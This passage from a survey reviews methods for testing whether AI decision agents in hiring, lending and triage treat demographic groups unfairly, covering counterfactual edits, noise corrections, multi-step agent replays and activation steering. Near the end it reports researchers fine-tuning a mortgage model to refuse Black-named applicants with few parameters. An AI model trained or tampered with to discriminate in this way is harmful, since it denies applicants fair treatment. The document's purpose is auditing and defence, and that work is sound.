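GPT-4o, the only commercial model tested, reacted less to race, gender and age than the equations imply, even though the prompt told it to consider demographic information. The researchers conclude that commercial models react little to demographic attributes, probably because their developers trained them not to. But GPT-4o also reacted weakly to certificates and volunteering, at around 40 percent of the effect in the equations, compared with 66 percent for race. In the violence task, it reacted more strongly to race than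 the equations imply, at 0.72 compared with 0.48.

Llama's figures are even harder to attribute to training against bias. In the violence task, its sensitivity was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven attributes, including race and the nurse's department. A model that reacted only to the rewriting of the text would produce much the same pattern, and the study did not include a paraphrase baseline to check for this.

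There is also no reason why a model that has never seen the invented population should reproduce its equations. The comparison makes more sense for the three smaller models that the researchers trained on the generated data.

### Which explanations match the effects

The benchmark is mainly meant to test methods that estimate how much an attribute influenced a model's output. Toker and colleagues score these methods on error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance is how far the estimate is from the individual causal concept effect. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a given answer. Suppose a better degree raises the probability of a recommendation by 0.30 and a change of gender raises it by 0.05. A method that gives these changes importance scores of 6 and 2 has the order right, although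 its scores are not probabilities.

The most accurate method searched a collection of other people's texts, rather than editing the original. It found the three texts most similar to the original that had the new value of the attribute, and compared the model's outputs. It judged similarity with a small language model trained on the same prediction task. The method's average error distance was 0.34, and it put 74 percent of comparisons in the right order. When the model under study was GPT-4o, the figures were 0.48 and 70 percent. The method needs a collection of texts from the same population, with the relevant attributes either labelled or predictable, which an outside auditor may not have.

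Estimates were much worse when another language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrote each text to change one attribute. They had an error distance of 0.55 and put only 49 percent of comparisons in the right order.

Prompt edits that fail this benchmark may still measure direct effects. The benchmark's correct answer is a total effect, so an edit that changes a candidate's race but not their degree will get the wrong answer even if it measures the direct effect perfectly. In a smaller test on the CVs, 49 percent of comparisons were in the right order when the prompt told Gemini to keep everything else unchanged, compared with 54 to 58 percent for three prompts that gave information about the other attributes. The improvement is small, so the difference between direct and total effects explains only part of the failure. Gemini may also have guessed wrongly about what else should change,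 since it saw the names of the related attributes but not the equations.

### How much weight the evidence supports

An agent can give too much weight to a fair path. In the invented hiring example, suppose records of past employees justify only 4 points per year of experience, but the agent gives 10. Members of group 1 lose 20 points through their shorter experience, and only 8 of those are justified. The other 12 come from the agent giving experience too much weight, which a complaint could challenge even if everyone agreed that experience is a legitimate criterion.

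An evidence reference is an explicit standard for how much a field should influence a decision, given what the field predicts. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, used two such references in simulated triage. They showed four models pairs of invented patients and asked which patient should get priority. In the main version, each patient had twelve numbers with clinical-sounding names. Eight always helped determine the patient's true risk. The other four were proxies, fields whose values tend to differ between two groups, although the prompt never mentioned the groups. The researchers controlled how much the proxies added to the true risk and could set this to zero.

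For each pair of patients, the test replaced one patient's proxies with the values that patient would have had in the other group. It kept that patient's background factors, the eight other fields and the second patient the same. Reliance is the resulting change in the probability that the model chooses the first patient, so it is a path-specific effect through the proxies.

They calculated the same change for two references. One is the rule that generated the risks, which shows what a decision-maker with full information would do. The other is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the 80 example patients in the model's prompt. It shows what the model could have learned from those examples.

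When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance was zero. The models relied on them anyway:

| Model | Reliance on proxies that predict nothing |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 points |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 points |

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. The language models hardly adjusted. For each model, they fitted a line relating its reliance to the regression's, where a slope of 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. Across four models and two sets of field names, the slopes ranged from −0.08 to 0.15. A repeat measurement for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose answers varied from run to run, gave a slope of 0.28, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.53.

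DeepSeek's results show why the size of a change can't reveal whether it is justified. When the proxies predicted nothing, its reliance on them was 24 points, almost all of it excess. When they justified 23 points, its reliance was 21, about the right amount. If the evidence had justified 40 points, a reliance of 21 would have been a shortfall, meaning that the model made too little use of relevant information. A counterfactual probe without a reference for how much reliance is justified would have reported nearly the same result each time.

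Reliance on the proxies also sometimes fell below that of the full-information rule. In one version without example patients, the rule's reliance was 10 to 14 points. When the proxies had names such as "community health index", Sonnet's reliance was 9.6 to 12.1 points lower than the rule's, so it almost ignored them. The names may be part of the reason, because a high community health index sounds like good news, even though higher values meant greater severity according to the prompt.

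The regression had an advantage over the language models because it was told that risk was a weighted sum and how noisy the examples were. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how hard it is to learn weights from a list of 80 patients, but that can't fully explain why the models relied so heavily on fields with no predictive value. In a simpler test with six fields, the researchers gave Sonnet the scoring rule with its weights, and its reliance on the proxies fell to exactly zero.

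In one condition with twelve fields, the models' reliance differed by up to 16.7 points but their accuracy by only about two, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

### Numbers that look like a scale

The models may have relied on the useless fields because a higher number looks like a greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four bands, which they labeled level 1 to level 4 in one version of the prompt and with arbitrary two-letter codes in the other. Both versions contained the same information, and the proxies still predicted nothing in either.

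| Model | Reliance with levels | Reliance with codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

Ordered levels increased reliance in all four models, although DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Qwen had the largest increase even though it could reason before answering in this test. Qwen still relied on the arbitrary codes by about 10 points, so the order of the labels doesn't explain all of the reliance.

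Income bands, credit tiers and neighbourhood deprivation scores are ordered fields whose values often differ between groups. If an agent treats such a field as a scale of merit or need, it can disadvantage a group without inferring anyone's race. An evaluator can check for this with little effort by replacing the levels with codes and rerunning the agent.

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real hospital records from 43,355 Black and White patients with diabetes, asking it which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's insurer and admission route, neither of which has a natural order. The researchers replaced these with values typical of the other racial group. Across 1,200 pairs, the average effect was 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the regression, and the interval from −0.5 to 0.9 rules out a large average effect. The replacement changed the patient's categories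 in only 379 pairs, but even among those the effect was only 0.5 points.

Despite that small average, a separate check showed that Sonnet could respond strongly to the insurer. The researchers changed a patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private company, to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and changed the scoring rule so that Medicaid coverage counted toward priority. Under this rule, Sonnet's choices should have moved by 10.4 points, but they moved by 40.3. A field can therefore have a very large effect on a patient whose insurer changes even when its average effect on a group is almost zero.

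An evidence reference can also justify giving a field an unfair weight. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol most, and because of past segregation, a person's neighbourhood depends on their race. Address would predict arrests well, so a reference based on those records would justify giving it a large weight, even though residents of the heavily policed areas may be no more likely to break the law. Wu and Xiao measure only whether a field's influence matches what it predicts, and leave open whether the field should be used at all.

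### When the causal graph is wrong

The equations in these tests are assumptions, and a wrong equation produces a wrong counterfactual. In the hiring example, the two-year gap in experience might exist partly because members of group 1 are younger on average. Age affects experience, but belonging to the group does not make anyone younger. If the records do not include age, they fit all three of these explanations equally well:

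| Cause of the two-year gap | Effect of changing only the name | Total effect of group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership explains both years | +3 | −17 |
| Group membership explains one year and age the other | +3 | −7 |
| Age explains both years | +3 | +3 |

The effect of the name is the same in every row, but the total effect depends on the explanation and can even change sign.

Data about age would help here, but more data can't always settle which equations are right. Kusner and colleagues call structural equations "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable. This is also why recourse can't be guaranteed when causal knowledge is imperfect. The equation for education in the CV benchmark goes well beyond what data could establish, because it puts four racial groups in order and assumes that each step has the same effect. People who deny that race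 is a separate cause would reject the equation altogether.

Toker and colleagues reply that their graphs do not need to match reality, because the benchmark measures effects on a model's output, not effects in the world. This is a good defence of the benchmark as a test of explanation methods, since a method that can't recover known effects in an invented population is unlikely to do better on real applicants. It does not support conclusions about how a hiring agent treats real women or Black applicants, which would require an approximately correct graph and CVs that resemble those people write. GPT-4o wrote all the CVs, and the statements mention the candidate's race, age and social background outright, which few real applicants would do.

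An evaluator who wants to estimate a total effect for real applicants can at least use sensitivity analysis to find out how much the answer depends on the graph. In the hiring example, if group membership reduces experience by g years, the total effect is 3 − 10g, which is negative whenever g is greater than 0.3. To conclude that the group is worse off overall, the evaluator needs to know only that the reduction is more than about four months, not its exact size.

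Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, examine what happens when a guessed causal model leaves out hidden common causes. In their law school example, the guessed model assumes that the background factors behind students' earlier grades are unrelated to those behind their test scores, but something missing from the records, such as family wealth, might affect both. The researchers build a predictor that is counterfactually fair under the guessed model, then let the two sets of background factors be correlated and calculate how unfair the predictor could become at different strengths of correlation. An evaluator can also work backwards by choosing an unacceptable level of unfairness, finding the weakest correlation that would produce it, and asking experts whether a correlation that strong is plausible.

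The true correlation can't be determined from the data, so the method gives a range of possible results instead of choosing the best model. The range can still be informative. Kilbertus and colleagues found that, even with strong hidden confounding, predictors designed to be counterfactually fair lost less of their fairness than ordinary predictors, including those that left out the protected attribute.

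Sometimes people disagree about which arrows belong in the causal graph, for example whether age or discrimination explains a gap. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues require a predictor to be approximately fair under several competing causal models at once. An evaluator can test an agent in a similar way by building a set of counterfactual texts from each graph and comparing the results. If the agent disadvantages the group under every graph, the finding does not depend on which graph is chosen. If the direction of the effect changes between graphs, as in the table above, the evaluator should report which assumption changes it.

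A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, objected that the method still needs a list of fully specified candidate models and that the paper does not explain where to get one. The same limitation applies to an audit. If every model on the list leaves out age, they may all give the same wrong result, that the group is worse off.

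## Probing agents that act over several steps

Most of the tests so far gave a model a complete file and asked for one answer. An agent with tools assembles part of the file itself by choosing which records to retrieve and what to write in its notes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, therefore argues that evaluators should examine the agent's whole trajectory, including the evidence it gathers and the actions it takes, as well as its final report.

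### One lending agent, edited in two places

Suppose a lending agent reads an application, decides whether to order a detailed check of the applicant's bank account, writes a memo and then approves or refuses the loan. For this applicant, the check reveals a large unexplained deposit. The agent behaves slightly differently under two names:

| | Emily | Lakisha |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent orders the check | 20% | 50% |
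| Chance of approval without the check | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of approval after the check | 60% | 58% |

An evaluator can change the name in the application and run the whole agent again. The approval rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 percent with the name Emily and 0.5 × 88 + 0.5 × 58 = 73 percent with the name Lakisha, a difference of 11 percentage points.

The evaluator can also make the edit just before the decision, when it can no longer change what the agent looked up. The evaluator saves the files from Emily's runs, including the memo and any bank records, changes the name throughout and asks only for the final decision. Four fifths of these files contain no check, so the approval rate is 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 58 = 82 percent, a loss of only 2 points.

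Within the pipeline, the total effect of the name is 11 points, of which 2 are its direct effect on the final decision and 9 come from the agent ordering the check more often. None of these numbers is the total effect of the applicant's race, because income, savings and deposit are the same in every run.

Hiding the name at the final step would recover 2 of the 11 points, and ordering the check for everyone would recover the other 9. An evaluator who changed the name only at the final step would miss those 9 points.

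An early edit can also miss a penalty in the final decision. If the check had revealed savings that the application left out, checking Lakisha more often would have helped her, which could have cancelled out such a penalty. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes a similar conflict, in which a retrieved document supports approval but also leads a later verification step to raise a flag. In one of the paper's worked examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the effect through a later step is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The later step would then account for 133 percent of the total, so reporting the two effects separately is clearer than reporting them as shares.

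The late edit also has a weakness. If the agent almost always ordered the check for Lakisha, most of the saved files would describe a process she would rarely go through, so the agent's responses to those files would be weak evidence of how it would usually treat her.

An applicant's name can affect an agent's later decisions through its notes, even after the name is removed. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studies how names change the wording of résumé summaries. In its hiring simulation, a model acting as the hiring manager receives only the job description and a summary, then rates the applicant's competence, initiative and fit from 1 to 10. If the name had made the summary less favourable, deleting the name from it would not undo that effect. Agents with long-term memory can also carry notes from one case to the next, so an evaluator has to reset the memory between the two versions of an application.

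### Chance at every step

Each step an agent takes adds randomness. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the resulting variation in a clinical agent that assesses a patient's urgency, orders tests, reassesses the patient when the results arrive, prescribes and documents the case. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing anything. Two runs of the same case disagreed about an action 8.7 percent of the time on average. The rate was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a judgement for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

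They also show why a flip rate is a poor way to detect a small effect. For a yes-or-no action on one case,

expected flip rate = average rate at which each version disagrees with itself + (difference in probability)²

Two runs of the lending agent with the same name disagree 27 percent of the time for Emily and 39 percent for Lakisha, an average of about 33 percent. Changing the name between runs shifts the approval rate by 11 points but adds only 0.11², or 1.2 percentage points, to that average. An evaluator could easily mistake the resulting flip rate of 34 percent for noise, although an 11-point loss in approvals is serious. Comparing the approval rates directly would reveal the loss.

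In the clinical agent that Bellibatlu and colleagues study, a test's result depends only on the case and the test ordered, not on how the prompt describes the patient. But if changing the description makes the agent order different tests, the later steps receive different information. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat this as a route by which bias can spread. They plan to measure it by holding the earlier action fixed, but have not yet done so. In a pilot with four cases, repeating the same description changed 5 of 24 actions and the largest demographic contrast changed 6, and they do not claim to have found a disparity.

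Randomness can also mislead an evaluator who replays a recorded run, because that run was just one of the possible outcomes. The evaluator needs to compare replays of the edited version with replays of the original from the same point. Suppose the agent approved Emily in the recorded run. The evaluator changes the name, runs the agent many times and gets an approval rate of 73 percent. Measured against the single recorded approval, that looks like a fall of 27 points, but rerunning Emily's unchanged application gives only 84 percent, so the difference is 11 points.

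Shah (2026) ran into this problem in *Causal Agent Replay* when trying to find which step caused an agent's failure. The method redoes one step, lets the agent continue and measures how the outcomes change. Redoing an irrelevant early step also redoes the decisive step after it, so the early step seems to matter. Shah addresses this by attributing the failure to the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome.

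Mahale instead reuses the original random numbers in the later steps, and tests this on an invented four-step chain. A retrieval step decides most of the outcome, the last step usually follows the retrieved result, and the other two steps do nothing. With fresh random numbers, a useless step and the decisive retrieval have exactly the same measured effect. With reused numbers, the useless steps correctly show zero effect, but so does the retrieval in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through the last step cancel out. A zero from a single replay therefore doesn't prove that a step had no influence.

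If an evaluator can't reuse the random numbers, setting the model to always choose its most likely word may still not make it repeatable. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried this with a model hosted by an outside provider, and its actions still differed in 2.3 percent of comparisons.

### AgentFairBench's conditions of increasing agency

Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench partly to test a prediction that giving a model more of an agent's machinery makes demographic disparities larger. They used 24 profiles for hiring and 12 each for lending and triage, and presented the six named versions of each profile with different instructions:

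- Decide directly.
- Reason step by step, then decide.
- Simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, then reach a consensus.
- Decide now or ask for one more piece of information, then give a provisional decision.

A longer prompt might change the answers by itself, so the study included a control instruction about as long as the instruction to reason (107 characters versus 101). The control instruction was to use only the profile and apply the criteria uniformly.

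The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They tested only Haiku and Llama in every condition in all three fields. The reported results for Sonnet and Fable cover only hiring, with the direct and debate instructions.

### Why six groups differ more than two runs

In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues calculated the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile and compared it with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large. They should have expected a ratio of about 2.25 even if the names had no effect, but they read the result as substantial disparity.

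To see why, suppose the names make no difference. The six scores are then six random draws from the same distribution. Let F(x) be the chance that a score is at or below some level x. That level falls between the lowest and highest of k scores unless all k are at or below it, which has probability F(x)ᵏ, or all k are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Adding up over all levels gives the average spread:

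average spread of k scores = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this comes to 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, which is 2.25 times as large.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If an agent approves an application 10 percent of the time regardless of the applicant's name, two runs will disagree 18 percent of the time, and six runs will include at least one disagreement 47 percent of the time.

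The correction compares the spread among six groups with the spread expected from six repeated runs. The researchers estimated the expected spread from their own repeated calls, so they did not have to assume a normal distribution. Before the correction, 32 of 40 comparisons exceeded the noise level. Afterwards only 10 did, mostly for Llama, whose answers were so consistent that its noise was close to zero and the ratio of spread to noise became unreliable.

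A second test checks whether the same groups consistently score higher. It shuffles the group labels among each profile's six scores thousands of times and compares the resulting gaps between group averages with those in the real data. This test can detect an effect too small to widen the spread noticeably, as long as the effect recurs across profiles.

### The small effect in hiring

The main analysis covered 34 combinations of model, field and instruction. In two of them, both with Llama, the six scores were clearly further apart than noise would explain, but the groups showed no consistent order in the shuffling test.

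Four other combinations, all in hiring, passed the shuffling test after correction for the number of tests: Sonnet and Llama deciding directly, and Sonnet and Fable deciding after a simulated debate. In each case, names associated with white men received the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. The variation between groups was only 0.16 to 0.31 times the random variation between repeated calls.

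Even so, the effect may matter for applicants near the cut-off. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50 percent of applications with white men's names and 65 percent of those with Black women's names. The ratio of these rates, 0.77, is below the 0.80 threshold that American regulators use as a warning sign. But this was the only one of the 34 combinations below the threshold, and it involved just 24 invented profiles.

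The direction of the effect also needs replication. The ordering appeared in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 added later, but all the models received the same profiles and the same 30 names. With only five names per group, a reaction to particular names could look like a reaction to race or gender. Haiku's result was close to significant when it reasoned first, and Black men's names scored lowest in that condition.

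The test detected no effect in lending or triage. It would have detected a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group's scores about 92 percent of the time, but a shift of 0.5 only about half the time. The results are therefore evidence against large effects in those fields, but they provide little evidence about moderate ones.

Disparities did not grow steadily as the instructions moved from a direct decision to a debate or a request for information. The control for prompt length gave results similar to those of the other conditions. In hiring, Haiku asked for more information about 17 percent of applicants with Black women's names and 8 to 13 percent of applicants in the other groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

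The most important limit is that every condition is a single call to the model, including the debate, in which one model plays both sides. When the model asks for more information, no tool runs, so it decides with the same file it started with. AgentFairBench could detect that a name makes the lending agent more likely to want the bank check, but it could not detect the 9 points lost because of what the check reveals. The lack of growth across the conditions is therefore evidence about instructions to deliberate, but it barely tests the prediction for agents that act over several steps.

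### Changes that should alter the decision

An agent that ignored the whole file would pass every name-swap test, so it is also worth checking whether decisions respond to facts that ought to matter. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) tested this with 224 cancer cases. The edits included reversing the result of a tumour test, adding a failed treatment and changing whether the patient had already had surgery. For each edit, Turk wrote down in advance how the treatment recommendations should change. Another language model then gave 1 for the right update, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. The average of these scores is the Causal Sensitivity Score.

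Six models scored between 0.31 and 0.47. They did best when a previous treatment had failed and worst on surgery, where scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.17. GPT-5's ordinary recommendations agreed best with those of expert oncologists, but it ranked only fourth in responding to edits. With six models, this mismatch could be due to chance.

Turk then repeated 100 of the surgery edits with agents that had to look up the patient's chart. Their prompts contained no chart, only a tool that could read its ten sections one at a time. The edit was in the chart, so it could reach the agent only through a working tool call. Scores rose for five of the six models:

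| Model | Whole chart in the prompt | Chart read through a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

GPT-5.4 read much the same sections as the others, which suggests that it found the changed information and did not use it. Without a record of the steps, one couldn't tell from the final recommendation whether an agentiled to look for the information or failed to use it. The other models' gains may not be due only to the tool, because the agents also received different instructions and shorter extracts.

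The surgery scores are weak evidence of a medical failing. Three medical professionals reviewed a sample and flagged 29 of the 49 surgery edits as incoherent, for example because they added an operation meant to cure a patient whose cancer had already spread. Some edits deleted the record of an operation but left other notes describing the patient as "post-op". A model that sensibly treated this as a clerical error would score 0. Likewise, when a test of a lending agent edits a salary, it must change that salary in every record the agent's tools can reach.

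### Comparing what actions mean

When an agent chooses among several actions, an evaluator must decide which actions count as the same. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a text adventure. An agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In another version it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Methods that reuse the model's random draws make the agent more likely to choose option 2 again, although the cautious choice is now a different option.

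Their method describes the action by a meaning that applies in both situations, such as cautious or courageous. It then works in three steps:

1. From the observed meaning, infer the hidden factors that could have produced it.
2. Use those factors to predict the meaning of the action in the changed situation.
3. Give more probability to the actions that fit this meaning.

The method needs only samples from the model, so it works with black-box access. The researchers tested it by changing a small model's internal state so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men. With the method, the most likely profession changed in 4 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent when they reused random draws token by token.

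The method was designed to preserve the profession, so the lower figure shows that it worked as intended, not that the agent would really have behaved this way. In an audit, the choice of what the counterfactual means can even hide the finding, because holding the profession constant while changing gender partly assumes that gender doesn't affect profession. The problem is confined to claims about individual runs. Pona and colleagues prove that their method, averaged over the hidden factors, gives the same action probabilities as running the agent in the new situation.

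An evaluator can group actions by what they do without using the rest of the method. If a lending agent requests "pay slips" in one run and "proof of income" in another, the evaluator should count these as the same action. Approving a loan at a much higher interest rate should count as a different action from approving it at the standard rate, even if the agent writes "approve" both times.

### Replays with working tools

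Few studies edit something partway through a run and then let an agent continue with real tools. The largest, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026), is about shopping. Cherep, Ma and colleagues built ABxLab, a system that sits between a website and an agent and changes each page before the agent reads it. They tested 17 agents in more than 80,000 experiments on a realistic shopping site, varying prices, ratings, product order and persuasive messages, such as claims that a product was scarce.

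All of these changes strongly affected the agents' choices, and the messages did so even when the products were otherwise identical. People were far less sensitive to the same changes. The experiments concern consumer choice, so the effect sizes can't be carried over to decisions about applicants or patients. But an evaluator could use the same technique for those decisions, for example by altering a candidate's online profile before it reaches a recruiting agent and leaving the application untouched.

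*Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses a similar edit on search agents. It removes one of the ten documents the agent received at one step, keeps the recorded steps before that point and reruns the rest. Its main finding is that a document's usefulness on its own does not predict its usefulness to an agent that searches in several steps. The study attributes every later change to the missing document, which is justified only if rerunning those steps without the edit would reproduce the original run.

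*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in an agent's run and executes the later steps again when it can, for instance by running code. Otherwise, it predicts their outputs. For a lending agent, a predicted credit report could introduce the associations that the evaluator is trying to detect.

Some evidence also suggests that bias can grow as agents pass work to each other. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used prompts to introduce gender bias into three multi-agent pipelines. The final outcomes shifted in ways that the agents' individual behaviour did not explain. Because the prompts introduced the bias, the result shows how bias can spread but not how often it arises without them.

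None of these studies swaps applicants' names in a hiring or lending agent that uses working tools to retrieve records. Morla and colleagues plan a version of AgentFairBench with working tools. Mahale published a detailed plan to test whether the steps that caused a regulated decision system's decisions can be identified from its logs, but had no live system to test.

Such a test also requires a record of what the agent retrieved and did at each step. In the European Union, people affected by certain high-risk automated decisions, including credit decisions, have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. But as Mahale points out, the duty to build automatic logging into such systems does not apply until 2 December 2027.

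## What tests inside the model add to prompt edits

Almost all the tests so far change something the agent reads. An evaluator who has the model's weights can also change the computation that leads to its answer. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. If the activations for texts about women differ from those for texts about men mainly by a shift in one direction, an evaluator can add that shift while the model processes a loan file that never mentions gender, and see whether the decision changes. Researchers call this activation steering.

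### How a steering test works

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) turned steering into an audit procedure in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. To find a gender direction, they gave each model sentences containing gendered words and stereotypes, and measured how much more strongly the model associated each sentence with women than with men. They then compared the average activations for sentences at the two ends of this scale, weighting sentences by the strength of the association.

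For the audit itself, they removed any mention of gender from the application and replaced the activations h at one layer with

h′ = h − p·u + λ·k·u

Here u is the gender direction, with length 1, and p measures how far the application already lies along it from a neutral point. Subtracting p·u removes whatever gender signal the file still carried, and the last term adds a chosen amount back. λ runs from −1 at the masculine end to 1 at the feminine end, and k scales this range to match the one found in the sentences. The remaining layers then run as usual. The researchers repeated this for 11 values of λ, fitted a straight line to the decisions, and took its slope as the result of the audit.

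Unlike a prompt edit, steering does not depend on the choice of a name, pronoun or title, but the steering direction can encode more than gender. Cyberey and colleagues included stereotyped sentences to capture associations that pronouns miss, so steering toward the feminine end may also make the applicant seem gentler or suggest a different occupation.

### Four decision tasks

Cyberey and colleagues tested open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on credit scoring, university admissions, medical exam questions and criminal verdicts. In admissions and medicine, prompt edits and steering both usually found differences below 1 percentage point, which is some evidence that steering does not produce a bias everywhere.

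The results differed in credit scoring. When the researchers changed the stated gender in 1,000 loan applications from male to female, Llama 3.1 8B's predicted probability of bad credit fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. Steering toward the feminine end gave a slope of −5.1 points. The first figure is a difference between two versions of an application and the second is a slope whose size depends on k, so their ratio doesn't measure how much of the effect the prompt edit missed, but the gap was large enough to investigate.

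The researchers did so with another prompt edit, leaving gender out and inserting first names from American birth records. With names that belong almost entirely to one sex, the gap on Llama was −4.3 points, close to the steering result. In a version of Llama adapted for finance, stating that the applicant was a woman raised the model's prediction of bad credit by 1.1 points, but both steering and the names lowered it. In these cases, steering pointed to a dependence that the original prompt edit had missed and that ordinary text could reveal.

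The size of that dependence is less certain. When the researchers also included names used about nine times as often by one sex as by the other, Llama's gap shrank from −4.3 to −1.3 points. Names used almost entirely by one sex may signal gender more strongly, or they may differ from the others in age, popularity or something else.

The criminal verdicts are harder to interpret. The models had to convict or acquit a defendant based on a single quoted remark. One prompt edit changed the remark from mainstream American English to an African American dialect, and another stated the defendant's race. The researchers also steered the models with two race directions, one found from dialect texts and the other from texts in which people wrote as members of different racial groups. The table shows the effect on convictions in percentage points, where positive numbers mean more convictions for Black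 defendants.

| Model | Dialect edited | Race stated | Steering, from dialect texts | Steering, from identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul 7B (adapted for law) | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

The two steering directions agree with each other better than the two prompt edits do, as Cyberey and colleagues emphasise, although their results for Saul differ by a factor of four, and in the admissions task the two race directions had small effects of opposite sign for Llama. This agreement doesn't show that the directions are accurate, because they largely overlap and should give similar results whether or not those results describe how the model treats real defendants. For three of the four models, both prompt edits led to fewer convictions of Black defendants, whereas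 both steering tests led to more. Nobody ran a further test with ordinary text, like the one with names in credit scoring, to show which method is the better guide.

Steering does not always show a larger effect than a prompt edit. In admissions, stating race as well as giving a matching name raised Qwen's acceptance rate for Black applicants by 3.2 points relative to White applicants. The two steering results were 0.9 and 0.1 points.

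To check whether steering disturbed the rest of the loan decision, the researchers also measured how much of the variation in predictions came from credit history, savings and other legitimate factors. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that steering left the model's use of those factors intact, but it does not show that a real application would ever produce the steered activations.

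### Matched mortgage applications

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, and differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.27 percent of applications with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. It gave different answers in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one. A rough calculation from these counts rules out an average gap of more than about 0.7 points either way under this prompt.

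The names did change the model's internal activations. For each pair of applications, the researchers subtracted the activations for the White-named one from those for the Black-named one, then averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

They then added multiples of the difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost every approval into a refusal. Steering approved applications with Black names the other way had little effect, and so did steering refused applications in either direction. Qwen2.5 14B also treated the two groups alike in its ordinary decisions, but steering it was most effective on applications with Black names. Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving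 coherent answers at the layers where steering had an effect, so its results are unusable.

Steering at the later layers did little, so the researchers tested whether the difference that builds up there still matters by taking it from layer 46 and adding it at layer 24. Ten times this difference was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They conclude that the late difference carries information relevant to the decision, but it may have worked at a lower multiple only because it is longer. The same problem weakens their placebo test, which used differences between names from the same racial group. These reversed far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter. A fairer placebo would be a same-race or random difference scaled to the same length, which would serve as a control for steering as a matched paraphrase does for a prompt edit.

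Edits to ordinary text give stronger evidence that the equal approval rates are fragile. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model rewrite the underwriter's instructions in search of a racial gap. Under the version that produced the largest gap, Gemma approved 37.6 percent of White-named and 10.0 percent of Black-named applicants in 500 new pairs. That version never mentioned race, but it told Gemma to consider whether an applicant's "name and regional markers" suggested social credibility. Another version that mentioned names produced rates of 24.4 and 2.8 percent. The best versions from the other two searches did not mention names and produced smaller gaps, with rates of 15.6 and 7.8 percent under one and 19.6 and 17.8 percent under the other.

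The researchers also fine-tuned the model to refuse applicants with Black names, using 500 pairs and fewer than 6,000 trainable parameters. This is a security concern for a lender, but it is weak evidence that the model was already biased, because the training taught it to discriminate.

### What can move a decision and what does

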